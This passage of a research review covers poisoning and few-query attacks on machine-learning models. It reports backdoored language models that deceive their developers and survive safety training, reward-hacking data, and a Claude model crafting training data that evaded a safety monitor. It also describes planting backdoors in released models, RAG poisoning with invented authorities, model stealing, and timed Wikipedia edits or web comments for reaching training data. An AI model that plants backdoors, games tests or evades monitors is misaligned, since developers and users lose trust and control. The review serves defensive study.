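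The regression model does not explain some results. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model from Google, learned the German backdoor without clean data when trained on at least 50,000 poisoned samples. The German backdoor also never appeared when Clarke and colleagues used plain gradient descent instead of a common variant that adapts the step size for each parameter. They tested only two small language models and mostly trained a small set of added parameters rather than the whole model, so the effect may differ in large-scale fine-tuning.

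### Screening and its limits

Developers who screen training data often judge samples one at a time or test a new dataset separately. Clarke and colleagues showed how testing a dataset separately can fail. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, in which an assistant games the stated test instead of doing the task properly. Each example included an instruction that openly asked for this behaviour. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to stop the behaviour from spreading to situations without the instruction.

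After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when the instruction was present, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model, a difference small enough that a developer might have concluded the data were nearly harmless. When these examples made up only 20% of a dataset of the same size and the rest were the model's own normal answers, the rate with the instruction rose to 15.7%. Without the instruction it stayed at 4.5%, so the safety technique had become a trigger with no attacker involved, and an ordinary safety test would have missed the change.

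Checking samples individually has a different weakness, because an attacker may be able to write harmful samples that pass. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model try to write training examples that would pass a monitor like Anthropic's own and still misalign a small research model. Claude could test its attempts against the monitor and eventually succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play. The experiment shows that such data exist, but not how easily an outsider could produce them. An outsider would usually have far less access to the monitor, which is only one of Anthropic's defences.

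### Backdoors that survive safety training

Further training after the poisoned stage could remove the backdoor. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sleeper Agents* by deliberately giving models backdoors and then applying standard safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and code with security holes when it gave a later year. The safety training included supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way.

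The backdoors persisted, most strongly in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their developers. Adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on the prompts the researchers had found but still misbehaved on the real trigger.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled all of the data that planted their backdoor, so this was not a few-sample attack. Their result shows that safety training can leave a well-established backdoor in place. A backdoor planted by 100 samples hidden in someone else's dataset might be weaker and easier to remove.

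Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to misbehave when they read news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour removed these backdoors effectively but worked poorly against simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the largest model they tested. A subtle trigger may be harder for a model to retain, in which case an attacker would have to choose between a trigger that is hard to notice and one that lasts.

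When Clarke and colleagues trained all of Gemma-3-4b-it's parameters on their German data, in most runs the backdoor appeared and then vanished during later passes over the same poisoned data.

Other experiments found that safety training can hide a problem without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues (2026), as described by Clarke and colleagues, studied models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Further training on helpful and harmless data stopped the misalignment on ordinary prompts, but it returned when a prompt resembled the original training data. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* found that clean reinforcement learning can even strengthen a backdoor. The outcome seems to depend on the trigger, the size of the model and whether the later training includes anything like the trigger. The effects of pretraining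 poison also vary in how well they persist, as Zhang and colleagues' four attacks showed.

### Poisoned downloads

A publisher can avoid the developer's safety training by poisoning a model after its release. In July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear did this to an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and change. Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* that it took about an hour and cost less than $100. According to ThreatCluster's security news summary *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats*, Paxton-Fear used ten training examples to plant a backdoor that could let an attacker run code on a user's computer.

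Paxton-Fear used ten examples, as Qi and colleagues did, and neither experiment is much evidence of an outsider's chances. Paxton-Fear controlled the training run, so the examples did not have to compete with a developer's clean data or get past a developer's checks. Someone who publishes a model trained this way needs people to download and trust it.

Many users already download altered models from strangers. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, counted more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Their parameters all differ from those of the original models, so a user can't detect a backdoor just by checking for changes.

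An attacker can also publish a poisoned dataset and wait for others to train on it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of coding agents, warns that a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters) can lead to an agent running an attacker's code. The attacker controls every sample in the published dataset but not the other data a developer mixes with it. Clarke and colleagues' findings suggest that this need not be a disadvantage, because the developer's clean data may supply the contrast that the backdoor needs.

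Someone who controls the model itself does not need even ten samples. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Bagchi (2026) asked AI agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 to plant backdoors in models that process both images and text. The agents inspected the parameters and edited them directly, without any training, and designed a visual trigger that people would not notice. The backdoors worked 93–100% of the time on content moderation and 78–100% of the time on reading text in images, while the models remained accurate on clean inputs.

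## Experiments that attack a finished model with few queries or documents

An attacker who has no access to a model's training data or parameters can still send it inputs and study the outputs. The number of inputs an attack needs depends largely on how much each output reveals. Some services return only a label, such as "spam", while others add a score for that label or a probability for every possible label. A label shows which side of the model's decision boundary an input lies on, and a precise probability also shows how far the input is from that boundary. A few dozen such probabilities can be enough to copy a simple model exactly.

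### Copying a model from its answers

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, demonstrated this on commercial prediction services. Their simplest target was logistic regression, which multiplies each of an input's d features by a weight, adds a constant β and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(w·x + β)))

The attacker chooses the input x and the service returns p, so only the weights w and the constant β are unknown. Rearranging gives

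w·x + β = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Each query gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries recover the whole model if the equations are linearly independent.

If a model has two features, three queries are enough to recover its parameters, however many examples the owner used to train it. If the input (0, 0) returns 0.622, the right-hand side is about 0.5, so β is about 0.5. If (1, 0) returns 0.924, the right-hand side is about 2.5, so the first weight is about 2. If (0, 1) returns 0.378, the right-hand side is about −0.5, so the second weight is about −1.

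On the two-class datasets that Tramèr and colleagues tried, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies gave the same output as the originals on every test input. This would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time. They also copied models through Amazon's and BigML's services, using models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. Copying a handwritten-digit classifier on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds.

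Larger models take more queries to copy because each parameter is another unknown. A neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with it on 99.96% of test inputs. At the same five queries per parameter, a model with a billion parameters would take about five billion queries.

The obvious countermeasure is to return less information. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still far outperformed attacks that saw only labels. With labels alone, copying a two-class linear model took about 2,050 queries on average, roughly 50 times as many as with probabilities, although 827 were enough for a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs. For neural networks, Tramèr and colleagues used an average of 108,200 label-only queries per model and doubted that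 stealing the model would still cost less than paying for its predictions. Hiding the probabilities therefore forces an attacker to make more queries, which may be enough to protect a large model but not a small one.

### One layer of a production language model

Copying a whole language model this way looks hopeless, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20. This layer takes the model's internal state, a list of h numbers, and multiplies it by a matrix W to produce a score for each token in the vocabulary:

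scores = W × (internal state)

The vocabulary is usually much larger than h. The LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and an h between 4,096 and 8,192, so their 32,000 scores can vary in only h independent directions. If a model had three tokens and an internal state of two numbers, every output would lie on one plane in three-dimensional space, and an attacker who plotted enough outputs would see the plane.

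In the same way, once an attacker has collected the scores for h prompts, each new list of scores is a combination of earlier ones. Counting the prompts needed to reach this point reveals h, the model's width. The method gave a width of 2,047 for Pythia-1.4B, whose true width is 2,048. The attacker can also recover W from the directions in which the scores vary, except for an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns.

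OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features to reconstruct the full list of log-probabilities a few tokens at a time. The table gives their upper limits for the number of queries, with costs in dollars. The last two figures for GPT-3.5 are estimates because the researchers did not extract that layer, in order to keep the weights secure.

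| OpenAI model | Queries to find the width | Cost | Queries to recover the layer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 2 million | 1 | 20 million | 4 |
| babbage | 4 million | 2 | 40 million | 12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 40 million | 200 | 400 million | 2,000 |

The attack was cheap, but it needed far too many queries to count as a few-sample attack. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it beyond one layer and no immediate practical consequences of learning that layer. The attack matters mainly because it was the first to extract precise parameters from a deployed language model.

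OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. Hiding the log-probabilities does not stop the attack, because an attacker can still infer the scores by adjusting them and seeing which token scores highest. This took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 for the best attack that saw log-probabilities. Removing customers' ability to adjust scores would stop the attack, but customers use that feature. Carlini and colleagues also considered limiting the number of adjusted queries for each prompt. But an attacker can open many accounts, so the provider would have to pool every customer's queries to enforce the limit, which creates a privacy problem.

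### Misclassified images

Many attackers only want the model to make a mistake and do not need a copy of it. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a model misclassify it. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate such a change from the gradient. One standard method takes about 44 passes through a 50-layer image network.

An attacker who sees only a model's predicted labels has to search for a change that fools it. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the first effective label-only attack on networks trained on ImageNet. This Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves towards the original photograph in small random steps, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. On the same 50-layer network, it took about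 1.2 million queries per image to converge, but far fewer to reach a change that people would barely notice. It also worked on two commercial models for recognising brands and celebrities, but these were harder to fool and some of the altered images had visible noise.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses queries more efficiently. The attack starts from a point on the boundary between two labels, tries many small random changes, records which ones produce the wrong label and averages the results to estimate the most direct way across the boundary. The table compares it with the Boundary Attack on ImageNet photographs. Each entry is the largest change to any pixel, as a percentage of the full brightness range, for the median image.

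| Queries per image | Boundary Attack, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, any wrong label | Boundary Attack, chosen label | HopSkipJump, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.2 | 5.7 | 61.5 | 32.9 |
| 5,000 | 23.4 | 1.7 | 59.6 | 21.9 |
| 20,000 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 32.6 | 9.1 |

Making the model give one particular wrong label is much harder than making it give any wrong label. Even after 20,000 queries, the HopSkipJump attack had to change some pixels by 9% to produce the chosen label.

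*SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) describes a drop from about a million queries per image to tens of thousands and then a few thousand, and presents an attack designed to work with a few hundred to a thousand. The attack saves queries by trying new directions instead of estimating the gradient. Attacks that can see the model's scores had already gone from hundreds of thousands of queries to fewer than a thousand.

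In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of queries again by choosing a better starting direction, based on the kinds of pattern that image networks are most sensitive to. With pixel changes of at most 5%, their label-only attack fooled an ImageNet network on 66% of images within 100 queries and 97.5% within 1,000. On Google's commercial image-labelling service, it succeeded on every image tested, with an average of 19 queries. In all these results, any wrong label counted as a success.

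Their comparison with HopSkipJump is less reliable. They report that HopSkipJump succeeded on only 15% of images within 100 queries and 21% within 5,000. But in the original HopSkipJump paper's test on a network of the same design, the median change after 5,000 queries was 1.7%, so more than half of the images should have met the 5% limit. Different versions or settings of HopSkipJump may explain the gap. The size of the new attack's advantage depends on this comparison, though its absolute figures do not.

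An attacker who has similar models to practise on may need very few queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, published in 2022, describes an attack that made the victim model give a wrong label chosen by the attacker more than 90% of the time, with an average of three queries per image. The attack developed each altered image mainly on a set of up to 20 substitute models and used the victim's answers to adjust it. The query count therefore understates the attacker's resources, just as a count of ten fine-tuning examples does when the attacker controls the whole training run.

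### Limits on queries and detection of attacks

A rate limit works well against the early attacks. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright noted that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 1.2 million queries take about 11 hours and 1,000 take 33 seconds, but 20 take less than a second. A limit low enough to stop an attack with 20 queries would also stop ordinary customers.

A service can instead look for suspicious patterns in its queries. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), label-only attacks may send tens of thousands of nearly identical images. Few honest users do this. The defence Blacklight computes a fingerprint of each query and raises an alarm when too much of the fingerprint matches that of a recent query. In a test by Liu and colleagues, it caught five of six older attacks every time and the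 sixth 95% of the time, after an average of 2 to 11 queries.

Blacklight also caught the basic version of the researchers' own attack more than three-quarters of the time. But when they added random noise to the queries to change the fingerprints, it caught none of the attacks, and 41–43% succeeded within 100 queries. This is a common outcome when an attacker knows which defence is in place.

Making the model itself harder to fool helped more. One ImageNet network had been through adversarial training, which here meant training on altered images with correct labels. Within 1,000 queries, the new attack succeeded on about half of the images against this network and more than 95% against an ordinary one, although the two networks also differed in design.

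None of these counts apply to attacks on a language model's refusals. A program can check whether an image attack has changed the label, but someone has to judge whether a chatbot's answer to a harmful request is harmful. The model may also refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 tries would succeed at least once 63% of the time. A success rate for such an attack therefore means little without the query budget and the standard for judging answers.

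### Poisoned documents that a model looks up

Many chatbots and search tools use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A retriever searches a collection of documents for the texts most relevant to a question, and the language model processes them before answering.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) say that the retriever must select a poisoned text for the target question, and that the text must then lead the language model to the attacker's answer. They gave each text a separate part for each requirement. With five such texts per question in a database of 2,681,468 clean ones, the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The attacker in this test could not see the database and had no access to the retriever or the language model.

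Five texts among 2.7 million is a poisoning rate of about 0.0002%, but the rate matters little because of how the retriever selects texts. It turns the question and every text into lists of numbers and selects the k texts whose lists are most similar to the question's. A poisoned text is selected if fewer than k others score higher, however many documents on other subjects the collection contains. One document can therefore be enough if it ranks highly for a single question.

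Adding clean text helps keep a poisoned text out if some of the clean text is about the same question. Suppose the retriever selects five texts, and one clean text in a million matches the question better than the poisoned one. A database of 2.7 million texts would hold about three better matches, so the retriever would still select the poisoned text. A database of 10 million would hold about ten, so the retriever would leave it out.

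*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) mentions a reproduction of PoisonedRAG in which the attack's success rate fell as the database grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand. This seems to conflict with the original result, which used millions of documents, but it could happen if the added documents were close to the target questions.

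Using one document instead of five makes the second condition harder to meet. If the retriever selects five texts, five poisoned ones can fill all the places, but a single one has to produce the attacker's answer alongside four clean texts. One approach is to state the correct answer in the document and claim that it is out of date. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that, with a simple version of this approach, the system still answered correctly when a question drew on the same fact but was not a paraphrase of the target question. The paper therefore also used a language model to write more general false information.

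Each poisoned document in *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the accepted answer, tells an invented story of how it was overturned and attributes the new answer to several authorities. In the paper's example, newly catalogued contracts supposedly show that a different actor played a part in a film. The researchers tested the attack on four language models, using 100 questions from each of three standard datasets and one poisoned document per question.

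| Source of the questions | Clean passages in the test | Clean passages in the full dataset | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 2.7 million | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 5.2 million | 74–80% |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 8.8 million | 61–63% |

The document collections were small, so these results are much weaker evidence than the success rates suggest. All 100 poisoned documents were in the collection together, and in the Natural Questions test they made up almost half of it. Each poisoned document competed with few clean ones and would have been easy to retrieve. Success was lowest with the largest collection, but size may not be the reason because the questions also differed. The language models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the model that wrote the poisoned documents also judged whether the attack had worked. The experiment shows that one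 document can often mislead a small model that reads it, but it provides little evidence of how often a retriever would find that document among millions.

### Filtering what the retriever finds

Zou and colleagues tried several defences, including rewording the question and rejecting text to which a language model assigns low probability, and concluded that they were insufficient. Other filters may do better against the same attack. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that many poisoned documents are easy to filter out because they repeat the target question word for word to improve their ranking. The attack it proposes avoids this repetition and mixes the false content with harmless text.

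They also tested TrustRAG, a defence that groups similar documents and discards suspicious groups. It reduced the attack's success rate but made the system substantially worse at answering questions that depend on retrieved documents. This trade-off is hard to avoid when a filter removes so much text, because the model cannot answer such questions from what it learned in training.

Another option is to have the model answer from each document separately and then combine the answers. A single poisoned document should then be less likely to determine the final answer, provided that several clean documents support the right one. Lu and colleagues mention a defence of this kind but did not test their attack against any defences.

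### How these budgets compare with poisoning

The numbers of queries, retrieved documents and training samples are not directly comparable, because they have different effects. Twenty queries may produce one misclassified image, and the attacker has to start again for the next. Five retrieved documents change the answer to one question for everyone who asks it, so an attacker with 1,000 target questions would need about 5,000 documents. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 training documents planted a backdoor that worked on any text containing the trigger.

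An attacker who queries a finished model also gets feedback sooner, because each answer can guide the next query. Someone who plants text for a future training run may wait months to learn whether it worked, and has to choose the trigger, payload and number of samples in advance.

Queries also leave logs, though an attack that needs only 20 queries is easy to miss among a customer's ordinary traffic. A provider can suspend an account during an attack or change the interface, as OpenAI and Google did, but it cannot take back a copied model or an adversarial image that the attacker already has.

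A poisoned document in a retrieval system can influence answers until someone finds and deletes it. Deleting a poisoned training sample, however, does not change a model that has already learned from it. The developer has to discover the resulting behaviour, then retrain the model or try to remove the behaviour.

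## Measurements of whether an attacker can get samples into training data

In most of the training experiments described so far, the researchers put the poisoned samples into the dataset themselves. An outside attacker has to publish the samples somewhere, wait for a developer to collect them and hope that they survive cleaning. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, noted that a vast literature assumed attackers could get samples into training data. Without poisoning any public data, they measured two ways an attacker could do so.

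### Expired domains in image datasets

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish a list of web addresses with captions instead of the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each user downloads the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years later. If a domain's registration lapses in the meantime, anyone can buy the domain and serve different pictures from it. An attacker who does this controls the pictures but not the captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

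In 2022 they looked up the domains in ten datasets and checked which expired ones were for sale. The table shows six of the ten. The figures in its last two columns are lower limits.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
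| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 41,000, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. Carlini and Terzis had needed to poison only 300 images to backdoor a model trained on 3 million, though they could also write the captions, which a domain buyer cannot. New datasets were exposed too, since COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect and some of its domains had expired by the day it was released.

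The attack only affects people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To find out how many do, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and sent few unrelated requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

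They then simulated the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M, using only images on domains they could have bought for $1,000. For each target picture, they found 1,000 images with suitable captions and replaced them with copies of the target. A model trained on this data gave the attacker's label to six of ten targets and wrongly flagged nine of another ten as unsafe. The attacker therefore doesn't need to control the captions. However, the model had trained on the same pictures it misclassified, as in Carlini and Terzis's three-image test.

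Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had actually done this. In CC-3M, they looked for domains that had changed both owner and content, and the only match belonged to a reseller showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious.

As a countermeasure, they proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The downloading program discards any image whose hash doesn't match. Six datasets now include hashes, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular downloading tool. Hashes can't help if the attacker controlled the page before the maintainer first recorded it.

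Hash checks also discard a lot of good data. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional, and three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

The conference that accepted the paper noted a concern that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so reveals no new flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that the checks were missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. Their reply seems right about the practical risk. Two small datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, did have hashes, but these gave little protection because nearly all the programs people used to download the datasets ignored them.

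### Wikipedia edits timed before a snapshot

An attacker may need to control a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained at the moment of copying. In 2022, the snapshots of the English Wikipedia started on fixed dates and went through the articles in a fixed order, at a steady pace, over nearly a day. An attacker could therefore predict when the process would reach a given article:

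copying time ≈ start of this snapshot + (copying time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could place an edit within about an hour of the true copying time. In 18 months of edit history, about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour.

Combining the two distributions gives an estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in a snapshot. The attacker's share of the tokens would be much smaller if each edit added only a sentence or two.

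Carlini and colleagues made conservative assumptions about timing. They counted an edit as too late if it might have missed the snapshot, and they allowed editors the longest possible time to revert it. But they left out account bans and limits on editing rates, which they expect would stop anyone from reaching 6.5% of the encyclopedia. The figure is more useful as a success rate for a smaller campaign. At 6.5%, getting 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot would take about 3,800 edits, each to a different article.

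Of the 35 other language editions of Wikipedia studied, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict, and datasets in those languages often depend more heavily on Wikipedia.

The researchers suggested two defences. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 90% of them from a malicious edit that editors revert after the average 2.5 hours. It could also hold each snapshot back and apply corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Holding it for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Both defences are weaker against subtle edits that no moderator notices.

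Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem but does not appear to have adopted either defence in this form. It has since replaced the old snapshots with new exports. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025), an engineering log, records that these exports come with hashes of the finished files. Users can check the hashes to confirm that they have the file Wikimedia published, but this does not detect malicious edits already in the file. The log does not mention random ordering or a review delay.

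The new exports use a table of current revisions, which is updated daily according to another Wikimedia Phabricator entry. The timing method may not work on this system, so the 6.5% estimate applies only to the old one. Some large developers may not use the public files. In January 2026 Wikimedia Enterprise, the organisation's commercial data service, announced partnerships with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity.

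### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open pretraining collection. Nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf and colleagues asked whether an attacker could get samples into Common Crawl by posting comments on other people's websites. The attacker they consider posts with automated software and doesn't know which pages a developer will collect.

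They estimated the chance of success as a product of three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts the comment) × P(text extraction keeps it) × P(filters keep the page)

For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced real comments in archived pages with poisoned ones, which were short question-and-answer texts averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the program that Dolma 3 uses to extract the main text from a page, and 71.9% of the inserted comments remained in the output.

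Dolma 3's filters removed most of the remaining pages. Rules about length, repetition and symbols let through 28.8%, a check for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Multiplied together, these rates come to 5.5%. The overall estimate is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, the number used in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Most attempts would fail because the page had no comments. A program that looked for comments before posting would need to place only about 6,300 comments, since roughly 4% of placed comments survive extraction and filtering.

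The 3.4% figure is probably too high, because it counts every page with comments, and many sites require an account. In a larger sample, only about 23% of pages with comments had a form that anyone could use. If the attacker can post only on those pages, and those pages survive filtering at the same rate, the number of pages the attacker has to try rises to about 820,000, but the number of comments to place stays the same.

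Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, to avoid harming them. They confirmed that automated posting works on test copies of WordPress, the most common platform, with default settings. Real sites may have spam filters or moderators, which the test did not include. The estimate is also based on pages that a crawler had already collected, so it does not account for the chance that the next crawl misses the page or that the owner deletes the comment before the crawl.

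The poison itself had little effect on whether pages passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time and the poisoned versions 5.5%, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The filters assess whole documents, so whether a short comment gets through depends mostly on the page around it. This may also explain why having a language model repeatedly revise the comments using feedback from the filters did not significantly increase how often they passed.

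As Graf and colleagues stress, 0.13% of Common Crawl would be more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes, but an attacker would have to target every page in the crawl to reach that share.

An attacker could also buy advertising space on thousands of sites without each owner's approval, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on archived pages. Most slots were empty because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl does not do. When the researchers reloaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but in separate frames that text extraction can't read. The little text that was extracted was not written by advertisers.

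### Rewriting the data

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages to improve their quality. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives rephrasing, using the four attacks from Zhang, Rando and colleagues' pretraining experiments. They inserted each attack into at least 250 documents that had passed the filters, then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

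| Planted text | What had to survive | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeated prompt after a trigger | Repeated text | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived in 70.0% of documents, but usually without the trigger, so training on them could no longer create a backdoor. Rewriting seems to defend well against strange strings but poorly against fluent claims. The trigger in these tests was a meaningless string of letters. Hu and colleagues' plain-prose poison, which uses an ordinary file path as its trigger, might survive much better, but Graf and colleagues did not test it.

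### Real output from anti-AI tools

Some opponents of AI already try to get bad data into training sets, so researchers can study the whole route into training data without posting anything themselves. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of several tools these opponents use. Poison Fountain is a service that sends crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Nepenthes is a "tarpit" that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time.

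They checked eight public addresses that Reddit users had said were serving such material. Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of them between January and June 2026. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes and only 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three addresses, so the count is weak evidence of how well the tools work when other website owners install them.

The researchers also searched part of FineWeb, a released pretraining dataset built from Common Crawl. The two crawls they searched contained 36 Nepenthes pages, and one of them (2.8%) was in FineWeb. This is close to the 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages that survived when they ran them through a reconstruction of FineWeb's filters. One page is weak evidence, but it suggests that such reconstructions, which Graf and colleagues also relied on, can be realistic.

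How much of an attacker's text gets through depends heavily on the filters. Poison Fountain's text passed 0.1% of the time under DCLM, 13.0% under FineWeb and 50.8% under C4, three widely used sets of filters for web text. Graf and colleagues based their estimate of 190,000 attempts on a single set of filters, so it could be much too high or too low for a developer that uses another.

The filters also selected text by format rather than accuracy. They removed most of the Poison Fountain text because it looked like technical documentation, and the rule that removed it excluded genuine documentation even more often. When Zhang and colleagues built their own tarpit pages, 91.9% passed FineWeb's filters, but only 16.4% passed when their paragraphs had no punctuation at the end.

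Filtering was least effective on code. The filters for StarCoder2, an open code model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. In a hand-checked sample, about two-thirds of the poisoned code had defects, both before and after filtering. These filters apply to code repositories, so an attacker would first have to upload the code to one.

Poison from three published attacks, including Rando and Tramèr's attack on human-preference data, also passed ordinary quality filters at rates within about six percentage points of those for its clean counterparts. The filters therefore remove poison mainly because they discard most web text.

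Developers may also reasonably decide to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that one standard set of filters keeps only 13% of raw web text, and that pretraining is surprisingly resilient to low-quality data. The second finding does not imply that pretraining is also resilient to text written to change the model.

### Private pipelines and the effect on a model

The largest AI companies do not publish their training data or their filters, so none of these inclusion rates applies directly to them, but their models' output provides some indirect evidence. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) found 2,029 malicious web domains that four models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta all produced. This suggests that each company's training data included pages that mentioned those domains, although some of the pages may have been warnings about them.

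*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) examines Chinese tokens in the vocabularies of OpenAI's GPT models that appear to come from polluted web pages. Given one such token, the models tend to produce related ones. The paper finds the same tokens repeated on a polluted news page in a public web dataset, and infers that similar text was in the models' pretraining data. Both papers suggest that unwanted web text gets through private filters, but they can't show what fraction gets through or whether a deliberate attack would succeed.

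Samples that get into the corpus may also have no effect on the model. Graf and colleagues' comments were about 50 tokens long, so 250 of them would hold roughly 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. To match that total, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments to survive filtering, which means placing about 210,000. The number could be higher still, because the filters might reject Souly and colleagues' gibberish more often than Graf and colleagues' fluent sentences.

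Shifting a model's opinion would probably take even more comments. The lowest poisoning rate in Graf and colleagues' training runs was 0.001% of tokens. In a corpus of one trillion tokens, that is 10 million poisoned tokens, or about 200,000 comments. An attacker would have to place about 5 million comments for that many to survive.

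## Reported incidents and surveys of practitioners

Outsiders can get poisoned samples into training data, but there is little evidence that anyone outside research has changed a working model this way. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected cases and counted 32 AI security incidents of all kinds. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI, held more than 1,200 entries by 2025, according to CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*.

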